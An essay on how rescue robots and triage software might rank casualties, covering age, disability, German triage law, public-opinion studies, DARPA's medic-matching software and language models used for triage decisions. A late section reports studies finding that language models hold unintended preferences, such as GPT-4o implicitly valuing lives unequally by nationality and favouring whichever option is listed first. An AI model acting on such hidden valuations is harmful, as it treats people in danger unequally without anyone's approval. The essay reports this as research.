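A robot goes to the woman if it maximises survival at one month or one year, but to the man if it maximises survival at ten years. Neither program has an explicit rule about age. But over ten years, most of the difference in survival comes from how long people of each age normally live, so the ten-year robot in effect ranks people by years of life left.

Training data can have a similar effect. If hospitals have treated disabled patients less intensively, fewer of them will have survived, and a model trained on the records will predict lower survival for such patients. A robot that relies on the model will give them less help. Even if the predictions match the records perfectly, they may reflect earlier judgements about whose lives were worth the effort.

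### Age and the fair innings

The economist Alan Williams popularised the best-known argument for favouring the young. Everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan, a "fair innings" in cricketing terms, and a person who dies early has missed more of it. *One and done?* quotes Williams as saying that dying against one's will is always a misfortune but that "it is not a tragedy to die in old age". He counted himself among the elderly people who should accept lower priority.

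The argument is about how much life people will have had when they die, so a robot that compared only their current ages could misapply it. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* makes this point by reading the principle as a concern for expected age at death. Suppose a 60-year-old will certainly drown without help, while a 50-year-old has an even chance of drowning and will otherwise live to 80. Without help, the 60-year-old dies at 60 and the 50-year-old dies at 65 on average, so on this reading the 60-year-old is worse off despite being older.

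One objection to putting younger people first is that the older person also stands to lose everything she has left, and may want it just as much. Another is that the rule discriminates by age. Persad and colleagues answer that everyone ages, so a rule that puts 25-year-olds before 65-year-olds can treat every person alike over a lifetime, unlike a rule favouring one sex or race. In a related defence, the philosopher Norman Daniels argues that prudent people who had to spread a fixed amount of care over their own lives would put more of it in the early years, to improve their chances of reaching old age.

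This defence works badly for a new technology. Someone who is 70 when a city buys its first rescue robots had no priority at 25, because there were no robots, and has low priority now. Daniels distinguishes fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts, and Brauer (2008) argues in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health* that the two are more closely connected than Daniels first thought. With rescue robots, the rule would disadvantage the first generation of old people, who never benefited from it when they were young.

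Babies are a difficulty for the complete lives system because they should come first if the aim is to help those who have lived least. Persad and colleagues put adolescents and young adults ahead of babies because the older group has received years of care and education and has formed plans that need a full life to carry out. Kerstein and Bognar object that society has often invested even more in a 40-year-old surgeon than in a 20-year-old student. They also note that in a survey cited in support of the system, 76% of respondents put a five-year-old first, ahead of a 20-year-old.

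Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, reply that only the upbringing to which everyone is entitled should count as investment, and that this ends at adulthood. Priority then rises with investment and falls with years already lived, so it peaks in young adulthood. The reply is consistent, but two opposing principles with adjustable weights can produce many different curves, so the result depends largely on the weights chosen. The fact that everyone ages doesn't help justify this curve either, because a baby who dies never reaches the favoured ages.

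A robot would also need more precise instructions than the system provides. Persad and colleagues call it a framework, not an algorithm. They favour giving one 20-year-old four more years over giving two 55-year-olds two more years each, but say that a lottery might be appropriate. Kerstein and Bognar propose a way to balance lives saved against years saved, and Persad and colleagues test it on a choice between 30 years each for two people and one week each for eighty. Saving the two would gain about 37.5 times as many years in total, but saving the eighty would help 40 times as many people. Because the second ratio is larger, the method favours saving the eighty, which Persad and colleagues find counterintuitive.

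A camera may be able to tell a 20-year-old from an 80-year-old, but mud, darkness or a helmet can hide a face. A program that uses age therefore needs a rule for people whose age it can't estimate. Treating them as old would give lower priority to people whose faces the camera can't see, such as someone lying face down.

### Disability and quality of life

Health economists often measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are calculated by multiplying years of life by a score for health. Persad and colleagues report that a measure used by Britain's National Health Service gave moderately impaired mobility a score of 0.85, so ten years lived with that impairment counted as 8.5 QALYs.

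Suppose a robot can rescue either a woman who uses a wheelchair or a man who does not, and each would live ten more years if they survived. Her rescue gain is 0.60 and his is 0.55. If her ten years count as 8.5 QALYs and his as 10, rescuing her is worth 0.60 × 8.5 = 5.1 QALYs and rescuing him is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. A robot that maximises QALYs would go to him, although going to her would be more likely to save a life.

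Kerstein and Bognar use a case to support counting quality of life. One patient would live for three more years, unaware of his surroundings, while another would have one year of active life with the people she loves. A system that counts only years would save the first. Persad and colleagues reply that a minimum standard, such as a conscious life, can handle this case without grading the quality of life of everyone above the minimum. That seems right, and it would still count the wheelchair user's ten years in full.

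They add that somebody used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. The philosopher John Harris called the unfairness double jeopardy, because a person has the bad luck to be disabled and then loses priority for it. Supporters of QALYs can answer that the measure also gives disabled people priority for treatments that would restore their health. But that priority doesn't help the woman in the water, who needs rescue rather than a cure.

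Scheduling can disadvantage disabled people even if nobody judges the value of their lives. When a deadline would be missed, the Moore-Hodgson method drops the person whose rescue takes longest. Suppose the robot has eight minutes, and freeing the wheelchair user takes all eight while freeing two other people takes four minutes each. The robot saves the other two. It chooses by the number of people it can save, not by the value of her life, and would make the same choice if she could walk but had a trapped leg that took as long to free. If only one other person is in danger, the robot has time to save either of them but not both. Choosing the shorter rescue then saves no more people, so using rescue time as a tie-breaker would count her disability against her for no benefit.

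Sensors also add bias. A camera can detect a wheelchair but not a weak heart, so a robot that predicts survival from people's health will tend to use visible conditions, even if invisible ones matter more.

### German triage law and its annulment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people with severe disabilities complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state had done nothing to protect them if intensive care ran short. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) agreed that the legislature had violated its duty to protect disabled people from disadvantage, but left it some freedom to decide how to fulfil that duty.

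The Court also allowed doctors to consider a patient's clinical prospects. Huster (2021), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, called the decision a disappointment. He argues that nobody had planned to put disabled patients at a general disadvantage, and that the Court undercut one of the complainants' main concerns by permitting the use of clinical prospects without giving reasons. His second point is the more serious one, because a ban on ranking by disability will not stop patients from being ranked lower if their disability reduces their chance of surviving intensive care.

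Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) summarises its main provisions:

- Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by a patient's current and short-term probability of survival.
- They could not consider disability, age or frailty.
- They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.
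- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The section applied to intensive care during shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease, so it would not have covered a robot at a flood. One clear strength of the section as a model for a robot is that it limits the estimate to the short term, which rules out the ten-year calculation that favoured the man in the river.

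The criterion also has a weakness outside hospitals, because it uses the chance of survival with treatment instead of the rescue gain. Patients who need a ventilator will usually die without one, so their chance of survival with treatment is nearly the same as their rescue gain. At the underpass, a robot following the criterion would go to C, who would probably survive without help.

The ban on withdrawing treatment would make a robot fully committed, so it would continue towards one man even after learning that three other people could be saved. The ban is easier to defend in a hospital, where a patient already on a ventilator would die if doctors removed it. A robot that has only just set off takes much less away from anyone by turning round.

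Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the section. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the Constitutional Court declared it void. The Court found that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, and that the federal parliament had no power to impose this. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, explains that in the Court's view the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight it. Two of the eight judges dissented.

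The Court did not decide whether short-term survival is a fair criterion, or whether the law may bar doctors from considering age. The annulled section counts as never having been in force, but the duty to protect disabled people remains. The Court indicated that Germany's sixteen states could pass similar rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), two days after the decision appeared, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules.

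*Systemising triage* describes pandemic guidelines that took different positions on age. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society ranked patients by clinical priority first and, among those ranked similarly, preferred people who had lived through fewer stages of life. Guidance in Canada and Pakistan contained similar ideas, and Pakistan's listed five age ranges. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the "fair innings" argument for favouring people who have lived through fewer life stages, and the Spanish ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

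The Australian and New Zealand rule uses strict precedence, with age as the tie-breaker. How much age matters therefore depends on how close two patients' chances of survival must be to count as similar. Age will rarely decide if the margin is one percentage point, but at twenty points it will often decide, and a younger patient can be chosen over an older one with a much better chance of survival.

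### Women and children first

The most famous rule based on personal characteristics is "women and children first" in shipwrecks. The captain of the Titanic ordered women and children into the lifeboats first, and 70% of them survived, compared with 20% of the men. To find out whether this was typical, Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, collected records of more than 15,000 people in 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011. Their main sample was the 16 ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, which earlier researchers had already studied.

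In that sample, 17.9% of the women survived, compared with 34.6% of the men. When Elinder and Erixson analysed all 18 ships individually, women had a clear advantage on only two, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, a clear disadvantage on eleven, and neither on the other five. Crew members in the main sample were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Children appear to have had the lowest survival rate, although records of their survival were available for only nine ships.

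These figures are strong evidence that people rarely followed the rule in a way that put women ahead. Some people may still have given way to women, who might otherwise have done even worse. Elinder and Erixson also suggest that the captain's policy matters more than men's moral feelings. In their fullest analysis, the captain's order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. This finding is less certain, because only three captains in the main sample gave the order, and a simpler analysis found an effect of only 1.9 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

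One defence of giving women priority is that they had more to gain from help, because heavy clothing and a lack of swimming lessons made them less likely to survive alone. If the survival rates in the main sample were people's chances without rescue, a rescue that always worked would raise a woman's chance of survival by 82 percentage points on average and a man's by 65. But the rates also reflect who reached the lifeboats first, and they are a poor guide to the chances of a particular woman who swims well. A robot that can see who is struggling to stay afloat has much better evidence of who needs help than a person's sex provides.

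The case for children is stronger. A small child usually can't swim and loses heat quickly, so the robot may have little time to reach her. She has also had very little of a normal lifespan, which is the reason the fair innings argument gives for saving her first. A designer who rejects that argument can still accept the first reason, since the robot can directly measure how urgent the danger is.

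### Responsibility for the accident

Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist and both end up in a canal. The robot can save only one, and their rescue gains are equal. Many people would want it to save the cyclist, because only the driver chose to take the risk. If the robot tossed a coin and the cyclist lost, she would die because of the driver's recklessness.

Uncertainty about who caused the crash is not enough on its own to rule out using responsibility to break ties. The robot may be wrong, for example if a driver it judged to be drunk swerved because of a stroke. But if it identifies the responsible person correctly 80% of the time, the innocent person dies in 20% of the ties it breaks this way, compared with 50% if it flips a coin.

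A better objection is that the robot would be acting as judge. A court would hear the driver's defence before convicting him, and in Germany or Britain it could not sentence him to death. A supporter can reply that breaking a tie is not a punishment, since somebody will die either way. But that reply fails if responsibility can outweigh a larger gain. If the robot halved the driver's rescue gain, much as Geisslinger's planner gives less weight to risks for people who caused them, his gain of 0.6 would count as 0.3. The robot would then choose the cyclist, whose gain is 0.4, and on average 0.2 fewer people would survive.

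It is also hard to decide which risks should count against a person. A swimmer who ignored a red flag took a risk, and so did a climber who set out in bad weather. Persad and colleagues warn that investigating whether patients have led healthy lives can be time-consuming, intrusive and demeaning. A robot with seconds to act could not investigate properly anyway.

Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. This rule also protects enemy soldiers, so a doctor may not delay treating a patient for having fired on the doctor's own side.

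### The medic who can save others

The principle of instrumental value favours people who can help others. It gives a medic extra weight because of the people she would go on to save, so it does not imply that her own life is worth more than anyone else's.

Suppose the robot at the underpass can go to B, whose gain is 0.5, or to a medic, whose gain is 0.3. If the medic survived, she would save on average two injured people on the road above who will otherwise die. Going to her would save an expected 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9 lives, compared with 0.5 for B, so the robot should choose her if it counts the people on the road.

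The weak point is the assumption that she could work, since someone who has nearly drowned will probably need treatment herself. If she has only a one-in-four chance of being able to help in time, she would save half a person on average, and the total falls to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so the robot should go to B instead. The argument is much stronger for vaccines, because health workers receive them while they are still well.

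Critics worry about how far the principle extends. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines considered patients' social worth and dependants, and drew criticism for favouring parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues want to limit the principle to people who are indispensable, and to the health problem at hand. Funeral directors, for example, might count as essential in an influenza pandemic but not in a shortage of intensive care beds. A robot could apply a similar limit by counting only the lives that the medic could save in the same emergency. It would then give no priority to a surgeon for the hundreds of people she might save over the next thirty years, or to a father for having three children.

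A robot can't easily verify someone's profession. A uniform may be under water, and anyone can shout that they are a doctor. Many more people would do so if they learned that doctors were rescued first. A dispatcher who knows the crew's names and equipment could provide better evidence, for instance through a radio tag on each responder.

### Family, friends and owners

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, Williams thinks the man has had "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough.

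Part of Williams's point is that love would be a different motive if people had to check it against an impartial principle before acting on it. The usual objection is that the stranger's life matters just as much, and that a rescuer who followed affection without limit could let ten strangers die for one friend. A defender of partiality can accept some limit without thinking that the husband should calculate it at the water's edge.

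Williams's reason for a husband to save his wife cannot apply directly to a robot, which has no wife. If a robot favours someone, it is following an instruction, which is the kind of general permission that Williams thought the husband should not need. Parfit's explanation of why a rescuer may save a friend doesn't cover a robot either.

A person can use a robot as a tool. If a father may swim to his daughter rather than to a stranger, it seems he may also send his own robot to her. A factory setting that always puts owners first is harder to defend, because the manufacturer has no personal ties to the people in the water and, in a public place, the setting would let people buy priority over others with the same need.

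Publicly owned robots are a clearer case. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, to whom Williams was responding, thought that a private rescuer may prefer someone he loves, but that a person in an official position, such as a ship's captain, can be required to overlook personal ties. A city's rescue robot is much like the captain in this respect.

Unlike guilt or profession, ownership is easy to detect. A home robot may be able to recognise its owner's face, voice and way of walking. This can cause accidental favouritism, because the robot may notice sooner when its owner is in trouble than when a visitor is. Under a "first noticed" rule, the owner would then usually be rescued first.

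### A ban on personal features

Germany has also considered these questions for machines. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission on self-driving cars, which published twenty rules the next year (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The rules are recommendations, not legislation. Some cover other matters, such as who is responsible for driving and who controls a car's data, but Rules 8 and 9 deal with choices between people in accidents that a car can't avoid.

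Rule 8 states that engineers cannot fully standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

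The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. One way to reconcile them is to consider when the choice is made. A manufacturer setting a general policy does not know who will be in any particular accident, so a policy that reduces injuries improves everyone's prospects in advance. Taurek accepted similar reasoning for the coastguard's ship. This reasoning does not cover a car that compares two identified pedestrians and sacrifices one for the other. But the distinction is harder to maintain once a car with the general policy is heading for those two pedestrians.

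The last part of Rule 9 uses responsibility more modestly than the canal example did. It protects bystanders without ranking the people already in danger, much like Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to help.

A rescue robot that is banned from considering personal features must still estimate each person's chance of survival, and age may help to predict it. Suppose an old woman and a young man are in the water, so far away that the robot can measure only their apparent ages. In their situation, rescue raises an old person's chance of survival by 0.6 and a young person's by 0.8. A robot that uses age goes to the young man and saves 0.8 lives on average, while one that ignores age has to toss a coin and saves 0.7. The ban therefore results in an average of one additional death in every ten such choices.

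Better sensors reduce the number of deaths caused by ignoring age. If the robot can measure breathing, movement and body temperature, these may explain most of the difference between old and young. If age would then change the estimated gain by only 0.02, ignoring it causes an average of one extra death in a hundred choices. The robot also assesses a fit 80-year-old by her own condition instead of the average for her age. Designers who want to ignore age therefore have a good reason to spend money on thermal cameras and radar.

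Deleting age from the program is not enough to enforce the ban, because a model can learn to use grey hair or a slow walk instead. Testers could show the robot two simulated casualties with identical breathing, temperature and movement, and change only how old they look. If the robot's choice changes, it is using age. The same test can reveal whether it detects everyone equally well. If it learned to recognise people mainly from pictures of walking adults, it may fail to detect a child or somebody in a wheelchair, and so leave them out when it chooses whom to rescue.

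## How people judge machine rescuers, and how current systems choose

A city that buys a rescue robot should expect the public to judge the robot's choices. Psychologists have tried to find out which choices people would accept, and whether they hold a robot to the same standard as a human rescuer. Military researchers are building software that ranks casualties the way a particular medic would, often using a language model.

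### One fisherman or two drunken motorboaters

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, asked people to judge an imagined rescue. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused the crash. Participants rated the lifeguard's choice on a seven-point scale.

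Earlier studies mostly used versions of the runaway tram, in which the robot either sacrifices one person or does nothing. People who want it to sacrifice the one may care about how many are saved, or may just dislike a robot that stands idle. In the boating case the lifeguard rescues somebody either way, so a dislike of inaction can't explain people's judgments.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking participants each judged one lifeguard making one choice. When the lifeguard was a robot, people rated saving the fisherman 1.01 points higher than saving the two motorboaters, a standardised difference of 0.60. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was 0.31 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Six more experiments brought the total to 3,752 participants.

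| Experiment | Participants | Who caused the crash | What people judged more harshly in a robot than in a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | The two motorboaters | Saving the two |
| 2a | 186 | The two motorboaters | Saving the two, but only for a human-like android |
| 2b | 266 | The two motorboaters | Saving the two |
| 2c | 446 | A single motorboater | No clear difference |
| 4a | 912 | Either side | Saving one drunk fisherman instead of two sober motorboaters |
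| 4b | 811 | Either side | Saving whoever caused the crash, especially the lone fisherman |
| 5 | 915 | Everybody or nobody | Saving one person instead of two |

The evidence that people condemn robots for saving the guilty is mixed. In experiment 4a, people judged an android no more harshly than a human for saving two drunk motorboaters and leaving a sober fisherman. They did judge it more harshly for saving a drunk fisherman and leaving two sober people, a choice that saved fewer people and favoured the guilty. In experiment 4b, the Czech repetition, people judged the android more harshly in both cases, by 0.40 points for saving the motorboaters and 0.76 for saving the fisherman.

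Across the experiments, people mostly agreed about which choice was better, whether a human or a robot made it, but they judged robots more harshly for making the worse choice. When Sundvall and colleagues pooled the results, approval for saving the culpable side was 0.29 standard deviations lower for robots than for humans, which is a small difference. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person judging the human would give a higher rating than one judging the robot about 58% of the time. For saving the innocent side, the gap was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

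Innocence had a larger effect than any difference between human and robot rescuers. In experiment 4a, people rated saving the culpable side 2.32 points less acceptable than saving the innocent side. The public survey, run with the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio, drew about 19,000 responses and asked only about a robot. Respondents rated saving the fisherman 6.32 out of 7 and saving the drunk motorboaters 2.94. When a motor failure had caused the crash, the ratings were 4.93 for the fisherman and 5.10 for the two motorboaters. Anyone could answer, and the questions came in a fixed order, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the change.

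A designer cannot derive a weight for innocence from these ratings, because the larger group never had more than two members and every rescue succeeded. People who preferred saving one fisherman to saving two drunk motorboaters might not prefer saving him to saving ten, or might change their minds if the robot had only a small chance of saving him.

In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Jukka Sundvall suggests that people hold robots to a stricter standard because they may see a human's bad decision as an understandable incident and a robot's as a sign of faulty programming. The experiments did not test this explanation. Such a response would be reasonable, since a lifeguard who chooses badly may choose better next time, while a robot with a bad rule will repeat the mistake, as will every other robot running the same program.

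### The Moral Machine and the limits of opinion surveys

The Moral Machine, a far larger online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues, showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asked which group the car should spare. It had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories by the time the results appeared in *Nature* in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

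Visitors also tended to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, but they preferred saving more people more strongly. In the Finnish studies, fault mattered more than numbers. The cases differ enough to explain this, because crossing on a red light is a much smaller fault than crashing a boat while drunk, and groups in the Moral Machine had up to five members.

A survey can show that a preference is common, but that does not settle what a robot should do. Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people, and hardly anyone would defend a rescue robot built on that principle. Rule 9 of the German ethics commission prohibits distinctions by age, although the preferences about age were among the strongest in the survey. Someone who accepts the preference for saving more people but rejects the one against homeless people must be judging these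 preferences by some other standard.

Defenders of surveys have a good argument for consulting the public, which pays for a city's robots and has to live with them. A fire service that knows people will be furious if its robot saves the drunk driver can explain its rule before an accident, or reconsider it. But this doesn't show that the majority should decide, or which majority would count. The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

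Chen and Xie (2026) note in *The Alignment Target Problem* that much research on aligning machines with human values uses how people would act in the same situation as its benchmark. But people do not always judge humans and machines alike, and they judge a machine's designers differently again. The same person may therefore give different answers to "What should a lifeguard do?" and "What should an engineer program a robot lifeguard to do?" The second question seems the right one for a rule written months before any accident.

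### Software that copies a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme measures how one person or group decides, adjusts software to decide the same way, and tests whether people are then more willing to hand decisions over to it. The programme does not look for a majority view because, as DARPA (2022) argued when announcing it, there is often no single right answer in combat, triage or disaster relief, and two seasoned leaders may choose differently in the same situation. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, contrast this approach with the usual practice of matching an algorithm to known correct answers or to a consensus of experts, which works where the experts agree.

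The researchers describe a medic by scores on several attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four:

- *Merit focus* is how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far the medic favours patients close to their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how much priority the medic gives to their own safety during triage.
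- *Search or stay* is how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

British trials kept merit and affiliation and added the quantity and the quality of life a patient could expect.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains how the company's software uses such scores. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula then picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own score.

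Suppose a thief and the man who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more severely. The model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.2 for merit focus and "treat the other man first" at 0.9. A medic who scores 0.5 is 0.3 from the first rating and 0.4 from the second, so the software chooses to treat the thief first. For a medic who scores 0.6, the distances are 0.4 and 0.3, so it chooses the other man. The order changes at 0.55, halfway between the two ratings, so a small error in measuring the medic's score can change who is treated first, as with distance thresholds.

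A single score may also be a poor description of how somebody decides. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewees differed in how much weight they gave the patients' characteristics and in how they reached a decision, with some using rules of thumb to simplify it. Two medics with the same merit score might therefore agree in the test scenarios but disagree in a case the test did not include.

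### Whether people delegate more to matched software

McVay and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Participants chose software matched to their own attributes over an unadjusted baseline in 85% of 256 decisions. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

The trust ratings from the same research make the figure less impressive. How well the software matched a participant correlated at about 0.23 with how much the participant trusted it, so the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible, because somebody who trusts one system only slightly more than another can still choose it every time. Participants also had to pick one of the two systems, which a medic in the field would not have to do. McVay and colleagues reported these results in conference slides,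 with less detail than a journal article would give. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on the same question, reports an effect in the same direction.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study in the programme, tested 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made choices in triage scenarios, then saw a simulated decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. However, the trust survey also asked whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, which almost guaranteed some of this effect.

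Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their further conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. On the regression's log-odds scale, showing an explanation instead of none raised trust more among people who disagreed with the decision (by about 0.39) than among those who agreed (by about 0.10), though the difference could be due to chance.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with military medics in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured each medic's priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions that were presented as another medic's but came from software either matched or mismatched to them, and said whether they would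 delegate to it. Dstl published no results with its announcement, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in April 2026 that the analysis was still going on.

The British medics learned only afterwards that they had been judging a machine. This design isolates the effect of shared priorities, but it doesn't test whether the medics would hold a machine to a stricter standard, as people in the Finnish studies did with robots. A medic who would delegate to a like-minded colleague might refuse to delegate to a machine that made the same choices.

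### One medic's priorities or one public rule

One argument for matching the software to the individual medic is speed. A medic with forty casualties cannot assess them all, and Dstl expects that medics who are more willing to delegate could get larger groups triaged and treated sooner. If experts disagree, any fixed rule will also go against the judgment of some competent medics. A medic who knows that the software follows her priorities can predict what it will do while she is busy, and it is easier to hold her responsible for decisions that follow her own judgment.

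But trust is a good sign only if the system deserves it. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents a measure of alignment as a way to establish appropriate trust. However, a medic may trust software matched to her because it repeats her own mistakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh shared values against the system's abilities and the accuracy of its beliefs.

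Accuracy in ordinary triage can matter more than matching a medic's preferences in dilemmas, especially when dilemmas are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 of every 100 decisions have an answer all medics would accept and 20 are dilemmas. One system finds the accepted answer 85% of the time and makes a particular medic's preferred choice in 90% of dilemmas. Another finds the accepted answer 95% of the time but agrees with the medic in only half the dilemmas. Both make 86 choices the medic would endorse. If only ten of the 100 decisions are dilemmas, the more accurate system makes 90.5 such choices on average and the other makes 85.5.

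The strongest objection to matching is that casualties do not choose their medic. With the same injuries, the thief waits or goes first depending on who is on duty. The annulled German triage law tried to reduce such differences by requiring two doctors to agree. Supporters of matching can answer that human medics already vary, so software that copies them adds no new unfairness. But a medic who dislikes a patient may set her feelings aside when she sees how badly he is hurt, whereas software set to a high merit score would apply it to everyone, and to far more people than she could treat herself.

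Some of these priorities may also be unlawful. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so a system would break it if it let a less badly hurt soldier go first for being in the medic's own unit. Dstl tested affiliation between casualties with comparable injuries, where it works as a tie-breaker. This is less harmful, but affiliation is still not a medical reason, and a coin toss would break the tie just as well.

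If every robot follows one public rule and that rule is wrong, they all make the same mistake, whereas medics judge differently and so make different mistakes. A service can reduce this risk by testing and revising the rule. People can also debate a published rule, which they cannot do with a medic's private scores.

A service could set one rule for merit, affiliation and quality of life, and let each medic adjust the other attributes. Those three are about whose life gets priority, and the casualty has a stronger claim than the medic to know that rule and have it apply equally. The search-or-stay and personal safety attributes are largely about how a medic works, and experienced people can reasonably differ on them.

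### Asking a language model whom to save

A language model will follow very different rules depending on its instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios in which each answer expresses a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert. A model passes if it picks the answer that matches the level specified in its instructions, so a high score shows that it can follow a given priority, whether or not that priority is good.

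*ALIGN* (2025) shows that a prompt can change whom a model treats first. In its example, the patients are a thief and the person who tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When the prompt asks for high moral desert, the same model, given the same patients, treats the other person first on the ground that he has more "moral merit". If a robot relied on such a model, whoever wrote the prompt would have set the priority rule, perhaps without realising it.

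Other researchers have looked for unintended preferences in language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that these models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then use its answers to give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They use these utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

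Nobody asked the model for that ratio, and it is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people follows a logarithmic curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Let *a* be 1 for both countries, and let *b* be 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Saving one person from the second country then has a utility of 2.3, the same as saving ten from the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the estimate of the second country's *b* is wrong by 0.7, the exchange rate changes from ten to one to about twenty to one or five to one.

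The form of the question can also create a false preference. A model that has to choose between two nationalities cannot answer that nationality is irrelevant, so it may fall back on some accidental feature of the question, such as the order of the options. If it picks the first option 80% of the time whatever the options are, it will seem to favour whichever nationality is listed first. Researchers can remove this effect from their results by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, but the model itself still favours the first option. A robot would ask the model only once, so in this example it would choose the casualty listed first in its prompt in 80% of ties.

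*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how language models and people choose between kidney patients, and found that the models weighed the patients' characteristics very differently from people. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even when that was one of the options. Giving a model the option of a lottery may therefore not be enough, so a robot that is supposed to break ties by lottery should have a separate program to detect the tie and draw the random number.

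Newer models reason at length before they answer, and *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores this reasoning on 1,000 moral scenarios, using more than 23,000 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores, so a model that is excellent at diagnosis may still overlook an important moral consideration. The scoring is designed not to reward one conclusion over another. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite choices in the same 30 cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance. A model with a good score has considered the relevant points, but the score does not indicate whom it would save.

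None of these studies supports letting a general language model choose its own priorities in a rescue. Kitware's design is safer in this respect, because the model only rates the options and a formula makes the choice. The ratings can still be biased, but testers can check them one at a time.

### Who sets the rule and who answers for it

An engineer, a fire service, a medic or a legislature could set a robot's priorities. The EU's AI Act regulates some of the systems that make rescue decisions, but does not specify whom a robot should save. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances or setting priorities for their dispatch, and triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A system that ranks casualties for ambulance crews would probably be covered by this list. A robot choosing between two swimmers is a less clear case, though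 it might count as high-risk under the separate provisions for AI in machinery and other regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to battlefield software from In the Moment.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose. It must also design the system to record events automatically and to let people oversee it. The service that uses the system must assign competent people to supervise it, monitor how it performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

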